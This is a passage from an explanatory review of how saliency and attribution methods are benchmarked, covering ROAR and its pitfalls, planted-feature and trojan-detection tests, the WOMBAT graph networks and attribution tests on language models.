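On photographs, removing the pixels that the gradient ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Each entry in the table is the average accuracy of five networks retrained on images with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared is a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them.

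| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |

The gradients in this table keep their signs, which probably explains much of the bad result. Removing the pixels with the highest signed gradients leaves those with the most negative ones, to which the output may be just as sensitive. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-scoring pixels. On ImageNet, the two ends of the ranking were almost equally informative. The tenth of the pixels with the highest gradients gave 67.63% accuracy, and the tenth with the lowest gave 66.75%.

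Squaring the gradients ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, ignoring sign, as an absolute-value heatmap does. This did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result. The well-known finding that gradients are worse than random guesses therefore applies to signed gradients, whereas many published heatmaps use absolute values.

SmoothGrad-Squared did less well in the reverse test. Keeping its highest-scoring tenth of pixels on ImageNet gave 63.25% accuracy, about the same as keeping a random tenth (63.60%) and worse than keeping the gradient's highest-scoring tenth. Hooker and colleagues give more weight to the removal test because it separated the methods much more. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

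How the removed pixels are arranged turns out to matter a great deal. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs that ignored both the model and the content of the image. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same area in a random place. Accuracy after retraining was:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
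|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

ROAR rates the rectangle as a far better explanation than the scattered pixels, although neither explains anything. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them, but not the middle of a large rectangle.

This suggests that a method's score could easily be improved by blurring its maps. Blurring can't add information about the model, since it uses only the original map. Yet when Song and colleagues blurred the maps, accuracy after retraining fell in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each score with the highest one nearby, which also makes maps smoother, lowered accuracy in 74. The comparisons covered three datasets and included both gradient saliency and gradient times input. On the unblurred maps, a measure of smoothness alone explained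 between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy.

They also construct an extreme case. Suppose an image has only two pixels, each randomly black or white, and its label is the colour of the first. A method that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score, even for a model that uses only the second. ROAR measures how much information about the label the marked pixels contain in the data. As with suppressor variables, this doesn't determine whether the model uses those pixels.

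Redundancy can cause the opposite error. If a model uses only one of two equally informative features, a correct map marks that one, but a network retrained without it can use the other and do just as well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until it has removed a whole set of redundant features. They recommend removing different shares of the pixels to detect this.

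The new network can also infer what was removed from the outline of the removed region, as with the masks in the logic-gate experiments. ROAD, a later variant, removes pixels differently to reduce this problem. Song and colleagues found that ROAD was still sensitive to blurring, which improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Planted features

Researchers can also know what a model uses by making only one feature predict the label. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and labeled each one positive or negative at random. They then altered the positive images, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or changing its brightness. Because the birds were unrelated to the labels, a network could beat chance only by detecting the alteration.

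They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, nearly all of a map's total score, ignoring signs, should fall on the region where the alteration appears. This also applies to images without the alteration, because a network may correctly classify an image as negative by detecting that the watermark is missing.

None of the five methods tested, which included gradient saliency, came close to this consistently. The best was SHAP, which is based on Shapley values and put an average of 69% of its score on the right region. That region covered an average of 40% of the image, so a uniform map would have scored 40%. The methods also tended to detect a watermark's presence more easily than its absence.

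In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept between half and all of the original labels, which made the birds useful again to varying degrees. They used the Shapley value of the altered region's effect on accuracy to calculate the smallest share of the score that the region should get. Gradient saliency followed this prediction only for watermarks, and only on images that contained one.

These results count against using heatmaps to find unknown watermarks, which is one of the main reasons for making heatmaps. As with BlockMNIST, they are less conclusive about whether the gradients mismeasure sensitivity, since a watermark drawn elsewhere might also change the output.

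Zhou and colleagues recommend planting a known feature in one's own data and checking whether a method finds it before relying on that method to find unknown ones. This test works only if the network has to use the planted feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an earlier benchmark that compares scores between pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained to classify backgrounds could ignore the foreground objects even when these are strongly correlated with the labels, so a method shouldn't be penalized for giving the objects low scores, a problem that random labels avoid.

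Trojans are planted features that make an otherwise normal classifier give a wrong answer. In 2023, Casper and other researchers planted trojans in an image classifier and checked whether 16 attribution methods could locate the patches that triggered them. Only occlusion consistently did better than a blank image. The task suits occlusion because the patch is small and covering it removes the cause of the wrong answer. In ordinary photographs, most evidence for an answer is backed up by other evidence elsewhere in the image, so the result doesn't show that occlusion would find what a normal classifier uses.

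### When the model combines several features

In the planted-feature experiments, the network needed to detect only one feature. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also tested networks that had to combine several. Their images were black squares of 64 by 64 pixels that could contain the letter A or B, a large white box and a small white box, all in random positions. They trained networks to follow seven rules by choosing which label each combination got. In one of the simplest rules, the answer is yes if the large box is present, while a more complex one requires both boxes.

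The networks were almost perfectly accurate on new images of every combination. Because the images were artificial, Kim and colleagues could also change one object at a time and confirm that the network followed the intended rule.

They scored each of ten methods, including gradient saliency, by how well the highlighted region matched the objects that mattered. The score was the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered, and they counted anything above 0.5 as correct. For simple rules, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed badly on some kinds of image. For complex rules, no method reached 0.5 on average, and the maps often highlighted objects that didn't matter. Maps from networks with different rules became hard to tell apart, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from them. Natural backgrounds made the worst cases even worse.

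The scoring is questionable for rules that depend on a missing object. One network uses the letter only if the small box is absent. On an image without the box, the benchmark treats only the letter as relevant. But adding a box would make the network ignore the letter, so the empty space where a box could go is relevant too. The benchmark lowers a gradient map's score for nonzero values there, even though they are correct.

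This is a fair test of whether a map points to the objects behind an answer, which is what most users want from it. It is a less fair test of the gradient, which measures sensitivity. The ten methods did not include gradient times input or occlusion by name, but they did include layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which are closely related to gradient times input.

### Networks with built-in answers

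Even a network trained on carefully designed data might have learned something unintended. Rao and other researchers avoided part of this problem in 2022 with a test called DiFull. They showed a classifier several images in a grid and disconnected parts of the network so that only one image could influence the output being explained. Any nonzero score on the other images must therefore be wrong.

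All three methods should pass because they satisfy sensitivity (b), which means they give zero to any pixel that can't affect the output. The only exception is an occlusion patch that overlaps two images. The test is good at exposing methods that give nonzero scores to irrelevant regions, but it doesn't check how a method divides the score within the image that matters.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. These are graph networks, in which each atom has its own list of numbers and repeatedly receives messages from the atoms it is bonded to. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, and their construction shows exactly which atoms each decision depends on.

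After the last round of messages, every atom has a match score s, which is 0 if it doesn't complete the group and at least 1 if it does. A final step, the readout, combines these into one output. Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of it:

- First readout: the largest s in the molecule
- Second readout: 1 − the product of max(0, 1 − s) over all atoms

Both give a positive output exactly when the molecule contains the group, so they always lead to the same decision. The next table gives the probability, averaged over the 14 networks, that an atom in the group scores higher than an atom outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

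| Method | First readout | Second readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values (estimated by sampling) | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The collapse in the second column is a case of saturation. Suppose one atom has s = 2 and all the others have s = 0. The factor for the matching atom is max(0, 1 − 2) = 0, and a small change in s leaves it at 0, so the slope for that atom is zero. The slopes for the other atoms are also zero, because each is multiplied by the matching atom's factor. If s is exactly 1, the function has a kink, and common software returns a slope of zero there. In both cases, every atom scores zero under gradient saliency and gradient times input.

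Integrated gradients avoids the problem, as it did with the fireboat photograph. With the first readout, the gradient passes only through the largest s. If a molecule contains two copies of the group, one copy may get all the credit and the other none, as happened with the maximum of several numbers.

The study doesn't test occlusion, but occlusion's behaviour is fairly easy to predict from the networks' design. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom. If a molecule contains one copy of the group, removing any atom that the group needs changes the second readout from 1 to 0, so occlusion finds it. If there are two separate copies, removing an atom from one leaves the other intact, so the readout stays at 1 and every atom scores zero.

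The experiment shows that the gradient can do almost perfectly on one network and no better than guessing on another that gives the same answers, so a good result on one benchmark is little reassurance about a network with a different last layer. Nobody knows how often trained networks behave like either version, and Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about this. They also warn against using *WOMBAT* to declare one method better than another.

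They also built two networks that detect the same group and give identical outputs for every real molecule, but one passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for the first network, but with the second it did so for only 7.6% of molecules. The inputs that integrated gradients uses between an empty molecule and a real one are not real molecules, so the two networks can behave differently on them.

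### Tests on text and language models

Planting features in text is straightforward. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, a small network could tell the two groups apart only by using the articles, and it did so with more than 97% accuracy. They used these reviews to test attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores. The network put 8.6% of its attention on the articles, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. The experiment didn't include the three methods discussed here, but the same reviews would be a good test of them because the right answer is known for every word.

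Large language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. In 2025, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can find the example that matters most. In their prompts, most of the examples fit more than one rule, and a single example shows which rule is right. For instance, a prompt might contain lists of numbers whose answer is both the first number and the largest, and one list whose answer is the first number but not the largest. A model that correctly answers a new list with the first number should have relied on that one example, so that example should get the highest score.

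The decisive example was generally harder to find with gradient-based methods in larger models. This is discouraging because the models people most want to explain are much larger than the image classifiers in most of these benchmarks. The trend also means that good results on a small language model may not carry over to a larger one from the same family.

The test assumes that the model needed the decisive example. A model that already tends to apply "first number" rather than "largest number" could give the right answer without it, and a low score for the example would then be correct. Deleting the example and running the model again can check this. If the answer stays the same, the example wasn't necessary for that model. Checking each example in a ten-example prompt takes ten extra runs, but if two examples support the same rule, deleting either one alone may not change the answer.
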